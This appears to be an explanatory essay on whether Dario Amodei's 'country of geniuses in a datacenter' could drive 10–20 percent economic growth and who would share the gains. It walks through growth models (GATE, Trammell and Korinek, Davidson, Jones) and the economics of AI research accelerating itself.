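# Could a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" produce very fast economic growth, and who would decide how the gains are divided?

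## What is the "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and what is claimed for it?

A "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is an AI system that outperforms the best human experts in most fields and runs as millions of copies at once. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, introduced the phrase in October 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about the good that AI might do. He has since forecast that such a system could make economies grow by 10 to 20 percent a year, compared with about 2 percent in rich countries now. He also thinks that producing the new wealth will be easier than distributing it.

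Amodei avoids the more usual term, artificial general intelligence, because he finds it imprecise and full of science-fiction baggage. He writes "powerful AI" instead, and gives it six properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing.
- It can do whatever a person working remotely can do with text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and internet access, such as ordering materials or directing an experiment, and it does these things better than the most capable humans.
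- It takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and finishes them alone, asking for clarification when it needs to, as a good employee would.
- It has no body, but it can operate robots, tools and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on unrelated tasks or join up as a team.

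The definition is loose enough to cover very different amounts of thinking. A million copies at ten times human speed would do the thinking of 10 million people, while five million copies at a hundred times human speed would do that of 500 million, about three times the US labour force. The speed applies only to thinking, and Amodei adds that the physical world or slow software may hold the copies back.

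The six properties also don't specify what the AI would cost, which matters for its economic effects. An AI lawyer that is better than a human one but costs ten times as much will not take much of the human's work. Late in the essay, Amodei says he expects people to stay useful for as long as AI remains expensive or inefficient at some tasks, but he expects AI to eventually become too cheap and too broadly capable for this to last.

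In January 2026, Dario Amodei repeated the definition in a second, much darker essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He asks what a national security adviser should worry about if a country of 50 million people appeared around 2027, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, statesman or technologist, and able to take ten cognitive actions for each one of ours. Economic disruption is fourth on his list of five worries, after hostile AI, terrorism and the seizure of power. The 50 million is hypothetical, and he does not derive it from a count of chips. Quartz counted 12 uses of the phrase "country of geniuses" in the essay.

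In 2024, Dario Amodei thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or take much longer. In early 2026, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that he was 90 percent confident it would arrive within ten years, and that his hunch was far sooner.

### The growth figures

In the 2024 essay, the range of 10 to 20 percent referred only to poor countries, and the essay has no comparable figure for rich ones. Amodei noted that several East Asian economies had grown by about 10 percent a year in the late twentieth century, and guessed that AI advisers to finance ministries and central banks might help poor countries match that rate. He then added another 10 points for the natural spread of new technology. He called the resulting 20 percent "a dream scenario" and said it would not happen by default.

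By January 2026 Amodei no longer limited the claim to poor countries. He cited the earlier essay as suggesting that "10–20% sustained annual GDP growth" may be possible, without saying where. He gave Patel the same range for "the economy" and ruled out 300 percent. The 300 percent figure came up because the industry's stock of compute (the chips and running time that AI needs) was roughly tripling every year. He argued that this could not continue forever, because compute would eventually make up most of the economy's output and could then grow no faster than the economy.

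Dropping the restriction matters because the precedent does not apply to the United States. South Korea and Taiwan could grow so fast partly because they started far behind and could buy or copy machines and methods that richer countries had already developed. The United States has nobody to copy, so growth of 10 percent there would have to come from new technology arriving several times faster than it ever has. There is no historical case to check that against.

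He became more confident as his claim became broader. In 2024 he was "hopeful, though not confident" that AI could bring unprecedented growth to the developing world. He was more confident that AI would invent new technologies than that it would fix economies, which are full of human constraints. In the conversation with Patel, he said that growth and economic value "will come very easily" once companies can build the models, but that "distribution of benefits" will not.

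At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, Amodei gave a lower figure for growth, 5 to 10 percent, and paired it with 10 percent unemployment, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Could Increase Both Economic Growth and Unemployment*. Fast growth and high unemployment do not normally occur together, since firms that are expanding fast need to hire. Amodei granted that "it's just never happened that way before." He concluded, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Government Should Help Ensure AI's Economic Upside Is Shared* (2026), that this is a time to "worry less about disincentivizing growth" and more about whether everyone gets a part of it.

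*Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) develops that thought most fully. Governments usually treat growth as fragile, so they hesitate to tax and redistribute for fear of damaging it. AI might change that tradeoff by making growth robust while replacing human thinking across the board. Amodei wrote that the danger is an economy stuck on the "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting", and he followed the warning with policy proposals. A month earlier, in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, Lichtenberg (2026) had described him as "changing the narrative" on jobs. If so, the change was mostly one of emphasis, since in the June essay Amodei still sees a decent possibility of large and lasting job losses.

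None of these essays and interviews contains a model that yields the growth figure, but Anthropic does have economic models. Reuters' *Anthropic's Clark says AI's impact accelerating quickly* (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark cited one in Bangkok on 17 October 2026, at the annual meeting of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. In that model, the US economy grows from $30 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030, a result Clark admitted sounds "very outlandish". This is a rise of 47 percent, or about 10 percent a year for four years, though The News International's *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* (2026) called it nearly double.

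According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Model Puts U.S. GDP at $44.4 Trillion in Extreme AI Scenario* (2026), the $44.4 trillion figure comes from the most extreme of the company's scenarios. The modest one reaches $34.1 trillion, or growth of a little over 3 percent a year. Both growth rates are lower if the dollar figures include inflation. So for the years to 2030, growth in Anthropic's most extreme scenario is roughly at the bottom of Amodei's range.

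### Three claims, not one

Amodei combines three claims, each of which could be true or false regardless of the others. The first is that automating work raises output. The second is that it also makes AI more capable, because building AI is itself a kind of work. The third is that sharing the gains is harder than producing them.

Amodei's tone on AI building better AI has shifted. In a footnote to his 2024 essay, he expected it to happen but to matter less than people imagine, since a smarter system still has to wait for experiments, data and people. By January 2026 he was writing that AI already produced much of Anthropic's code, and that a model able to build its successor alone might be only one or two years away. In June he thought this process "may supercharge that growth even further". These positions can just about be reconciled if AI improves very quickly while hospitals, building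 sites and power grids do not. In that case, fast progress in AI is not by itself evidence of fast economic growth, and the two need separate tests.

The claim that sharing the gains will be harder than producing them could be wrong in two ways. Growth may also turn out to be hard, or markets may spread a good part of the gains without much help, as they did with mobile phones, which Amodei mentions as a luxury that soon became cheap. In 2024 he was fairly hopeful that people in rich countries would get access to new treatments, but he treated inequality of wealth as a separate, harder problem.

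### The economics behind the argument

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all finished goods and services a country produces in a year. Growth means the yearly percentage change in GDP after adjusting for inflation.

Economists describe where output comes from with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. The commonest one is

Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

Here Y is output, L is hours of labour, and K is capital (machines, buildings, computers and software). A is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. Statisticians can't observe TFP directly, so they calculate it as a remainder, which includes measurement errors as well as the effects of better technology and management. The exponents are rough values for a rich country.

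For small changes, the formula implies that output growth equals TFP growth plus 0.4 times capital growth plus 0.6 times labour growth. If TFP grows by 1 percent, capital by 3 percent and labour by 1 percent, output grows by 1 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 2.8 percent.

When capital grows but the workforce doesn't, each new machine adds less output than the last. If output starts at 100, doubling the capital stock raises it to 132. Doubling the stock again takes twice as many new machines but raises output only to 174, because the same workers have to run them all. A datacenter is hard to fit into this formula because it is capital, since somebody owns the chips, but it does the work of labour. Economists use "automation" to mean the switch of a task from human labour to machines or software. If enough tasks switch, the shortage of workers that lowers the return on machines might ease.

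The same formula also applies to pay. The marginal product of labour is the extra output from one more hour of work, and in a competitive market firms bid wages up to about that level. If another baker adds $200 of bread a day after the cost of flour, a bakery that offers $120 will lose the baker to a rival that offers $150. Marginal product depends on the other inputs available. In Amodei's example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Employers with few rivals can pay less than this theory predicts.

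The labour share is total pay divided by national income. The rest is the capital share, which goes to the owners of machines, buildings, software and other capital. The exponent in the formula above fixes the labour share at 60 percent, but this is an assumption, and AI might well make it false. EconoTimes reports that in Anthropic's extreme scenario, capital receives a larger share of output than workers do.

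Whether the shares move depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of machines. σ is about 0.5 if firms respond by using 5 percent more machines per worker, and about 2 if they use 20 percent more. Inputs are called complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

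Shoes show the two extremes of σ. A shop with 100 left shoes and 100 right shoes has 100 pairs to sell. If it receives 900 more left shoes, it still has 100 pairs, so one more left shoe is worth nothing and one more right shoe is worth a whole pair. Here σ is zero. Now suppose the shop has 100 pairs each of two brands that customers cannot tell apart. If it receives 900 more pairs of one brand, it has 1,100 pairs to sell, but a pair of the other brand is no more valuable than before. Here σ is infinite. Abundant AI makes human work very valuable if the two go together like left and right shoes, but if they are interchangeable like the two brands, AI can make a country rich without raising anybody's wage.

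Most real cases lie in between. The next table shows the effect of multiplying capital by ten while holding labour fixed, in an economy where each starts with half of income. The formula is Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

| σ | Output | Wage | Labour share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times as high | 3.3 times as high | 91% |
| 1 | 3.2 times as high | 3.2 times as high | 50% |
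| 2 | 4.3 times as high | 2.1 times as high | 24% |
| Infinite | 5.5 times as high | Unchanged | 9% |

In the row for σ = 2, the workers' share of income falls by half while their pay doubles. People arguing about AI often confuse a falling share with a falling wage. The table only covers adding more of the same capital, whereas automation changes which jobs capital can do, and that can lower wages outright.

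### How fast is 10 or 20 percent?

Growth compounds, so small-looking differences in the rate become enormous within a decade.

| Growth per year | Years for output to double | Output after ten years, from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 122 |
| 5% | 14.2 | 163 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 259 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 619 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 1,379 |

The economy would grow by about two thirds in ten years at the low end of what Amodei described at Davos, and sixfold at the top of his usual range. In the strict sense, explosive growth means that the growth rate keeps rising, say from 5 percent to 10 to 20, so even a steady 20 percent would not qualify. Some authors use the term more loosely for anything above 30 percent a year.

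Output per person in the United States, which economists usually use to represent the technological frontier, has grown by close to 2 percent a year for about 150 years. Electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers all arrived in that time without changing the long-run rate much. Total output grew somewhat faster because the population also grew, but population growth adds at most a percentage point a year in today's rich countries. Over 150 years, growth of 2 percent a year multiplies income per person by almost 20. The same rise would take 31 years at 10 percent and 16 years at 20 percent.

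## How could automating work raise growth?

Growth in rich countries is steady because firms can build more machines but cannot build more workers. The stock of capital grows by whatever people invest, minus whatever wears out:

growth of capital = saving rate × (output ÷ capital) − depreciation

Suppose a country invests 30 percent of its output, and 5 percent of its capital wears out each year. When it has $2.50 of capital for every dollar of yearly output, its capital grows by 7 percent a year. The workforce grows more slowly, so each new machine adds less output than the last, and the amount of capital per dollar of output rises. If it reached $5, most investment would go toward replacing worn-out machines, and capital would grow by only 1 percent a year. At $3.75, capital grows by 3 percent. If the workforce grows by 1 percent a year and new methods make each worker 2 percent more productive,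 output also grows by 3 percent, and both can keep growing at that rate indefinitely.

Labour is the scarce input here, so the most profitable inventions are those that make workers more productive. Such inventions have raised labour productivity in rich countries by about 2 percent a year since the Industrial Revolution, according to Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), a review of growth models.

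Automation has always been part of that process. When machines take over half of the tasks that people still do, the same number of people move into the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as much labour. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, growth is steady. So as long as some tasks still need people, these models predict no lasting acceleration from automation, which matches the past two centuries.

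### When machines can do all the work

Trammell and Korinek begin with the simplest formula for an economy in which machines can replace workers completely:

Y = AK + BL

K is capital and L is labour, as before. A now stands for the yearly output of one unit of machinery working alone, instead of total factor productivity, and B is the output of one unit of labour. Machines now add to output even if nobody runs them. A is also the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, so if A is 0.5, a machine needs two years to build a copy of itself.

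As machines pile up, BL becomes a negligible part of the total and output is close to AK. Output per unit of capital is then A, and it stays at A however many machines there are. Putting that into the equation for capital gives

growth = saving rate × A − depreciation = 0.30 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 10 percent a year

Output is proportional to capital, so it also grows by 10 percent a year, and nobody has to invent anything.

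Adding machines can sustain growth even if they are imperfect substitutes for workers, provided output per unit of capital stays above some positive floor. This floor exists whenever σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is above 1. With σ = 2 and equal starting shares for capital and labour, output per unit of capital falls as machines multiply, but never below a quarter of its starting value. With σ at 1 or below, there is no floor, and growth from adding machines eventually fades.

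This floor on growth may be low, however. *GATE* (2025), a model of automation built by the research group Epoch AI, starts from a world with $450 trillion of capital and $110 trillion of yearly output, or 24 cents of output per dollar of capital. If machines without workers matched that figure, the saving and depreciation rates above would give growth of only 2.3 percent a year. For growth of 10 percent, machines alone would have to produce about twice as much per dollar as machines and workers now produce together, and for 20 percent, more than three times as much. This may be less demanding than it sounds, since much of today's capital is housing and roads, but full automation would bring fast growth only if the machines were cheap relative to what they produce.

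If A rises, growth accelerates. In today's economy, making workers 2 percent more productive each year adds 2 percent a year to output, and the growth rate stays constant. When machines build machines, improving them also makes their number grow faster. If engineers raise A by 2 percent a year, starting from 0.5, output grows by 12 percent a year at first, 15 percent after ten years, 19 percent after twenty and 27 percent after thirty-five. Two percentage points of each figure come from improving existing machines, and the rest comes from building more of them. Trammell and Korinek expect research to shift towards improving machines once workers no longer limit production, which would make a rise in A more likely.

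People might save less as they get richer, but the return on investment would be very high. Trammell and Korinek show that, under standard assumptions about how people weigh the present against the future, saving cannot fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating.

They also argue that an economy like this could arrive without a sharp fall in the cost of robots. If someone can build a machine that does all human work at some price, rising wages will eventually make it worth buying. But this could take a long time. If wages grow by 2 percent a year, they will take about 116 years to catch up with the cost of a robot that is ten times as expensive as the worker it replaces.

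### Land and materials

Even robots need somewhere to stand and something to be made of. Trammell and Korinek therefore add an input that nobody can produce more of, and call it land. Output now grows by the growth of technology plus a × the growth of capital, where a is the share of income that goes to inputs people can accumulate. In the long run capital grows as fast as output, so

growth = technology growth + a × growth

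growth = technology growth ÷ (1 − a)

Today a, the share of income that goes to inputs that can accumulate, is about 33 percent because it includes machines but not workers. If machines also took over people's work, a would rise to perhaps 95 percent, with the other 5 percent going to land and natural resources. The next table shows long-run growth when technology improves by 1 percent a year.

| Share of inputs that can accumulate | Long-run growth per year |
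|---|---|
| 33% | 1.5% |
| 80% | 5% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 95% | 20% |

Growth no longer accelerates, but it can be very fast. Its rate depends heavily on the share of income that goes to land and resources. If that share were 10 percent instead of 5, growth would be 10 percent instead of 20.

Growth could take a long time to reach its long-run rate of 20 percent. If the automated economy starts from today's 24 cents of output per dollar of capital, with the same saving and depreciation as before, growth is about 3 percent in the first year and takes roughly a century to reach 10 percent. It rises slowly because better technology raises output per dollar of capital by only about 1 percent a year. If the machines start at 50 cents per dollar, growth is above 10 percent immediately. So the cost of the machines also affects whether people alive today would see fast growth.

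Trammell and Korinek think hard resource limits are a long way off. Natural resources account for less than 5 percent of income, and that share is not noticeably rising. Sunlight brings more than 5,000 times as much energy to the Earth's surface as humanity uses. The rare metals used in electronics are spread thinly throughout the Earth's crust, so people can keep mining them if they have enough energy.

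The energy argument is weaker at high growth rates. If energy use rose in step with output, a 5,000-fold margin would last 430 years at 2 percent growth, but only 89 years at 10 percent and 47 years at 20 percent, which still allows decades of fast growth.

The low share of income that goes to resources suggests that they don't severely limit growth at present demand, but it is weaker evidence about demand a hundred times larger. Trammell and Korinek accept that the share may have stayed low only because people kept inventing ways to use resources more sparingly. If such inventions stopped keeping up with demand, a growing share of income would go to resources and growth would eventually slow, even with everything automated. They expect growth to accelerate for a substantial period before then.

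*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper about the consequences of very fast AI progress, considers covering 2 percent of the oceans with solar panels to multiply the world's energy use by 100. The panels would need about 20 billion tons of copper, three times as much as all known and estimated undiscovered deposits combined. The paper proposes extracting copper from poorer rock, which is plentiful. It estimates that the crust contains 132 trillion tons of copper and that 15 percent of this would be enough, though by its own figures 0.015 percent would be. But poorer rock takes more digging and more energy per ton of copper, which makes machines more expensive to build. That would lower A, and growth with it, long before the copper ran out.

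### GATE: automation that pays for more automation

The formulas so far describe an economy after machines have taken over the work. GATE is an attempt to model the transition, and its main addition is to link automation to investment in compute.

In GATE, investment pays for chips and for research into better chips and algorithms. An algorithm that halves the computation needed for a job counts as a doubling of the chips. Training larger models with this compute increases the fraction of tasks that AI can do, and running the models supplies "digital workers" for those tasks. The digital workers raise output, and part of that output pays for more compute, so the economy can in effect accumulate labour.

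Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the summary published with the model, projects growth of 2 to 20 times the recent world average of about 3 percent a year during automation. Investment in compute may exceed 10 percent of world output, about fifty times its level when the summary was published. Potlogea and Ho later reported in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025) that growth in the model can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks, and that growth above 30 percent requires AI that can do about 50 to 70 percent of them.

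They then assumed that investors were unsure whether AI would ever get past 30 percent of tasks, that AI developers captured only part of the value of their research, and that workers could not move to new tasks. Even with these obstacles added, growth was 12 percent a year at the point where AI could do 40 percent of tasks.

These numbers look surprisingly high given that GATE treats tasks as complements, with σ of about 0.6, so the tasks AI cannot do limit the gains from automating the others. The main reason they are still high is that people move to the tasks AI cannot do. Suppose digital workers are unlimited in 30 percent of tasks, and everybody who did those tasks switches to the other 70 percent. GATE's formula then gives about 2.5 times as much effective labour, and output rises by the same multiple once capital has caught up. If this happens over five years, growth is 20 percent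 a year. Much of the surge is therefore a one-off gain spread over a few years, and fast growth continues only while AI keeps taking over more tasks.

Several assumptions push GATE's growth up:

- Every task becomes automatable with enough compute.
- AI without a body can do physical work as well as a person can, with no need for robots.
- A single planner invests for the good of everyone, so there are no competing firms, and new technology spreads without delay.
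- By default there is no land or other fixed input.

The assumption that technology outside AI never improves has the opposite effect. The value of σ could be too high or too low. Epoch AI took it from studies of how easily capital replaces labour across the economy, which may differ from how easily one task replaces another.

GATE's predictions for the near future are far from reality. On its default settings, the best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, fifty times the $500 billion total that OpenAI's Stargate project had announced. The same settings give growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call "extremely unlikely". They take the investment gap as some evidence that the world is investing too little, but allow that investors may see something the model lacks, which seems more likely given the size of the gap. GATE supports the claim that the feedback loop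 between compute and output can be powerful better than it supports any particular growth rate or date.

Anthropic's paper *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* describes its extreme scenario, the $44 trillion one, as well beyond ordinary forecasts of AI's effects, and compares it instead with GATE and similar models.

### Data as a by-product

GATE leaves out data, although AI needs data as well as compute to learn a job. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) builds a model around it. In the model, doing a task produces data about that task, as when a law firm's cases become material for training an AI lawyer. The data makes machines better at tasks they already do and lets them take over new ones, which raises output and so produces more data.

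With a fixed amount of capital, this process is slow in the long run. The share of tasks that people do shrinks as a power of time, so the last few tasks take a long time to automate. If the share were inversely proportional to time, for example, it would be 100 percent in year 1, 10 percent in year 10 and 1 percent in year 100. People keep these last tasks because machines are still too inefficient at them to be worth the cost.

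When the economy can also accumulate capital, however, Farboodi and colleagues prove that growth becomes explosive, with output approaching infinity at a finite date. This holds even if tasks are strong complements, additional data brings steeply diminishing returns and machines wear out quickly. In the earlier formula, more capital increases production, and production keeps raising A. Wages still stagnate in the long run.

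No real economy can reach infinite output, so the theorem can only describe a trend, and a finite date could be ten years away or a thousand. It also assumes that data never loses its value. Records of how people did a job in 2026 may be of little help once the job has changed, and the feedback loop is weaker if old data becomes less useful.

### Davidson's case for 30 percent

Four years before GATE, Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) made a case for very fast growth from history and older growth models. Davidson wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. He used "explosive growth" in the looser sense, to mean that the world economy grows by more than 30 percent a year.

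Economic growth has sped up greatly over the past 10,000 years. By the estimates Davidson used, the world economy first grew faster than 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, faster than 0.3 percent around 1400 and faster than 3 percent shortly after 1900. In his explanation, any number of people can use the same idea at once, so doubling the number of workers and machines doubles output, and better ideas raise it further. For most of history, more output also fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop ended around 1880 because families in richer countries began to have fewer children, and growth then stopped accelerating.

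AI that can replace workers would restore the feedback loop between output and the workforce, since an economy can turn output into more AI much as it once turned food into more people. Davidson put the chance of sufficiently advanced AI this century at more than 30 percent, and the chance that it would then cause explosive growth at more than a third, so the chance of both was over 10 percent. He thought explosive growth was unlikely within about twenty years because economic statistics showed no sign of it.

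The historical evidence is mixed. Davidson cited the economist Michael Kremer's finding that, among five regions isolated from one another since about 10,000 BCE, those with more people at the start had better technology by 1500. This fits the idea that more people produce more ideas. But estimates of ancient output are very uncertain, and many economists see a single jump in growth around the Industrial Revolution, which is weaker evidence for another jump than a long acceleration would be.

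The economist Benjamin Jones reviewed the report and thought growth of 30 percent very unlikely. He objected to counting the past acceleration as a series of tenfold increases, because the multiple depends on guesses about ancient growth rates that were close to zero. He thought history reliably shows only an increase of about three percentage points. Davidson replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same argument to rule out growth of 3 percent. This is a good argument against ruling out 30 percent, but it does not show that 30 percent is likely.

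Jones's objection about machines is harder to answer, and it applies to Y = AK as well. In that formula, the millionth machine adds as much output as the first. But doubling the number of self-driving cars won't get anyone across town faster and may cause traffic jams. To keep growing, an automated economy has to find new things for its machines to make, which takes invention as well as investment. Jones also expected the owners of old equipment and the workers with old skills to resist being replaced.

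The two also disagreed about how much AI could raise income if it mastered only part of the economy. Jones calculated that making half of all tasks infinitely productive would raise income by just 50 percent, while Davidson calculated that it would quadruple income. The difference comes from σ. Davidson used two thirds, and his formula would give Jones's figure if σ were about 0.37. By the end of the exchange, they were closer on how long fast growth could last. Jones found a decade of 30 percent growth more plausible than a lasting period of it, and Davidson agreed that longer periods are less plausible.

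### Thinking without hands

The "country of geniuses" has no body, so by itself it automates only thinking. If thinking makes up half of the economy's tasks, the figures from Jones and Davidson suggest that output could rise to between 1.5 and 4 times its present level before physical work holds it back. At 10 percent growth a year, output would reach the lower level in about four years and the higher one in about fifteen. Automating thinking could therefore produce growth in Amodei's range for a while, but could not sustain it as Y = AK does. Sustaining it would require machines to mine the materials, build the factories and assemble more machines.

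*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that a $100,000 robot working almost around the clock could do the work of about five people who each earn $50,000 a year. Even with $25,000 a year in running costs, it would pay for itself within six months. That payback time is a reasonable guess for the first robots but not for the billionth, because the $50,000 wage reflects a shortage of workers that the robots would end.

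An estimate based on factories is more conservative. If an automated factory can build another in two years (A = 0.5) and three quarters of all factories are building factories, their number grows by about 32 percent a year. But few societies would put three quarters of their industry into expansion. If 30 percent of factories are building factories, the number grows by about 14 percent a year before wear and tear, close to the 10 percent calculated earlier.

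Robots that can build robots might still be poor at looking after children or serving dinner. Trammell and Korinek consider a case in which machines reproduce without human help, but people are still needed to produce the goods and services that households buy. If capital grows by 10 percent a year and accounts for 40 percent of their production, consumption grows by 4 percent a year.

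## Would AI that does research speed up its own progress and the economy's?

An automated economy needs new inventions as well as more machines, and AI might supply the inventions too. It could also improve the software and chips it runs on. Suppose a company runs 10,000 AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips, and they find an algorithm that does the same work with half the computation. The company can now run 20,000 AI researchers on the same chips. If they find another such algorithm, it can run 40,000. Better chips have the same effect, although somebody has to manufacture them first.

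People in the field call this loop recursive self-improvement. The loop speeds up only if the extra researchers outweigh the growing difficulty of research. The easy improvements tend to come first, so 20,000 researchers may take longer to find the second algorithm than 10,000 took to find the first.

### When does the loop accelerate?

Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how much work a given stock of chips can do with it. If the number of researchers is fixed, a simple equation for progress is

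dS/dt = S^(1−β)

Here dS/dt is the speed at which S rises, and β is the strength of diminishing returns to research. Dividing by S gives the growth rate, S^(−β). If β is zero, software improves by the same percentage every year. If β is negative, each discovery makes the next one easier, and the growth rate rises without limit. If β is positive, the growth rate falls toward zero. With β = 1, for example, software that has become ten times as good has a tenth of its original growth rate.

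According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), real-world research progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors fades in this way unless the number of researchers keeps rising.

If AI does all the research, however, the number of researchers rises in proportion to S. The right-hand side of the equation then has to be multiplied by S, which gives

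growth rate of S = S^(1−β)

The dividing line for β is now 1 instead of zero. Growth explodes if β is below 1, stays constant if it is exactly 1, and fades if it is above 1. The next table shows the difference if software takes one year to double the first time.

| β | Time for the second doubling | Time for the fifth doubling | Time for ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 years | 0.25 years | 3.3 years |
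| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 1.4 years | 4 years | 75 years |
| 2 | 2 years | 16 years | About 1,000 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as good. Even when β is 0.5, the explosion must eventually end, because every algorithm needs some computation to do useful work.

Many authors use r, which in this simple equation is 1 ÷ β. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles, so growth explodes if r is above 1. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a research note, collects estimates of r from the history of different kinds of software, including 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 1.4 for image recognition. The note gives 0.5 to 2 as a reasonable range for AI software, and about a 50 percent chance that software alone could sustain an acceleration.

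That range covers every row of the table, so we cannot determine from past data whether automating AI research would bring a thousandfold improvement in about three years or about a thousand years.

### Adding chips and the rest of the economy

Tom Davidson, who made the 2021 case for 30 percent growth, has since worked out with three co-authors how improvements in software, chips and other technology reinforce one another. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that growth becomes explosive if

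fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1−α)βA) > 1

Each f is the fraction of work that AI does in one part of the economy. Y stands for producing goods and services, S for software research, H for hardware (chip) research and A for all other research. Each β is the strength of diminishing returns in one kind of research, and α is the share of income that goes to capital.

The easiest way to read the condition is to imagine that the amount of AI labour rises by 1 percent. Each term then gives the further percentage rise in AI labour that results:

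- **fY**: AI does a fraction fY of production, so output rises by fY percent once ordinary machines have caught up. Higher output pays for more chips.
- **fS/βS**: Software research effort rises by fS percent, which eventually makes software fS/βS percent better. Each chip then supports that much more AI labour.
- **fH/βH**: Hardware research makes chips better in the same way, so a given amount of money buys more computation.
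- **fA/((1−α)βA)**: Other research raises total factor productivity by fA/βA percent. Firms respond by building more machines, which multiplies the gain in output by 1/(1−α). This also pays for more chips.

If the terms add up to more than 1, a 1 percent increase in AI labour leads to a further increase of more than 1 percent, and growth keeps accelerating. If they add up to less than 1, each further increase is smaller than the one before.

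Davidson and his co-authors set βS near 1, βH at 0.2 and βA at 3.1. The low value for hardware reflects how much chips have improved for each increase in research effort. With α at 0.4, the last term becomes fA ÷ (0.6 × 3.1), or 0.54 × fA, and the whole sum is

fY + fS + 5fH + 0.54fA

| What AI automates | Sum | Fraction needed for explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| The same fraction of everything | 7.54 × f | 13% |
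| Software and hardware research | 6 × f | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 5 × f | 20% |
| Software research only | 1 × f | About 100% |

These thresholds are surprisingly low, but crossing one only means that growth accelerates. If the sum is barely above 1, the acceleration could take generations to become noticeable.

Chips also account for two thirds of the 7.54. If βH were 0.5, AI would have to automate 22 percent of everything instead of 13. βH could easily fall that low, because many experts think today's chip technology is approaching physical limits. Forethought lowers its estimate for chips for this reason, though it still thinks better chip technology alone would probably sustain an acceleration.

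Davidson and colleagues simulated an economy in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of everything else. In the simulation, output becomes infinite within six years, a point called a singularity.

With the parameters above, the sum in this case is 1.33, of which software contributes 1. If βS were 2, software would contribute only 0.5, the sum would fall to 0.83, and there would never be an explosion. The break-even value of βS is about 1.5, well within the range that Forethought considers reasonable.

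The condition also ignores bottlenecks, because it assumes that σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 1. Under that assumption, if AI does 20 percent of hardware research, each tenfold rise in AI labour raises research effort by 58 percent, however far the human part of the work falls behind. If σ were below 1, the tasks left to people would eventually stop the gains. Davidson and his co-authors also extend their model to include bottlenecks, and growth still explodes in that version if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

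Nobody has good measurements of the f terms either. Epoch AI has made a start by listing over sixty AI research tasks and rating how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. The ratings are the group's own judgments, and converting them into fractions of research would also require knowing how much each task matters.

### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress cannot yet sustain its own acceleration without more chips or human researchers. That would require a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI models' results on many tests, to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate the current gain at about 9 percent, based on the speedups that AI engineers report.

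So the loop probably isn't self-sustaining yet, but the 9 percent figure is rough because it relies on people's estimates of their own productivity. The authors think the figure has been rising recently.

They also expect AI to help with some parts of AI development more than others, so progress could be very fast for a few months and then slow down again. Suppose half of the computation needed to train a model goes to a process AI can improve and half to one it can't. Even if AI reduced the first half to nothing, training would only become twice as efficient.

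In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to treating AI researchers as a single quantity. In the usual models, enough poor researchers can replace any brilliant one. That implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research each chip supports on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the company gets millions of AI researchers who have to wait for people to do the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks.

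Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has risen about 2.5-fold a year, while the research staff of leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold. Dividing the two growth rates gives returns of 1.07, barely above the required 1, compared with 3.45 for capability. When Tadepalli varied the inputs across the published evidence, both conditions held in 49 percent of simulations. The ranges of inputs are partly guesses, so this figure is not the probability of an explosion. Tadepalli also leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments.

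The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because their figures measure different things. The 9 percent is how much AI helps research now, while people still do much of the work, and the 1.07 is where past trends would lead if AI kept taking over more of that work. Both calculations hold the number of chips fixed, so their conditions are harder to meet than the 13 percent threshold, which allows chips to improve and increase in number.

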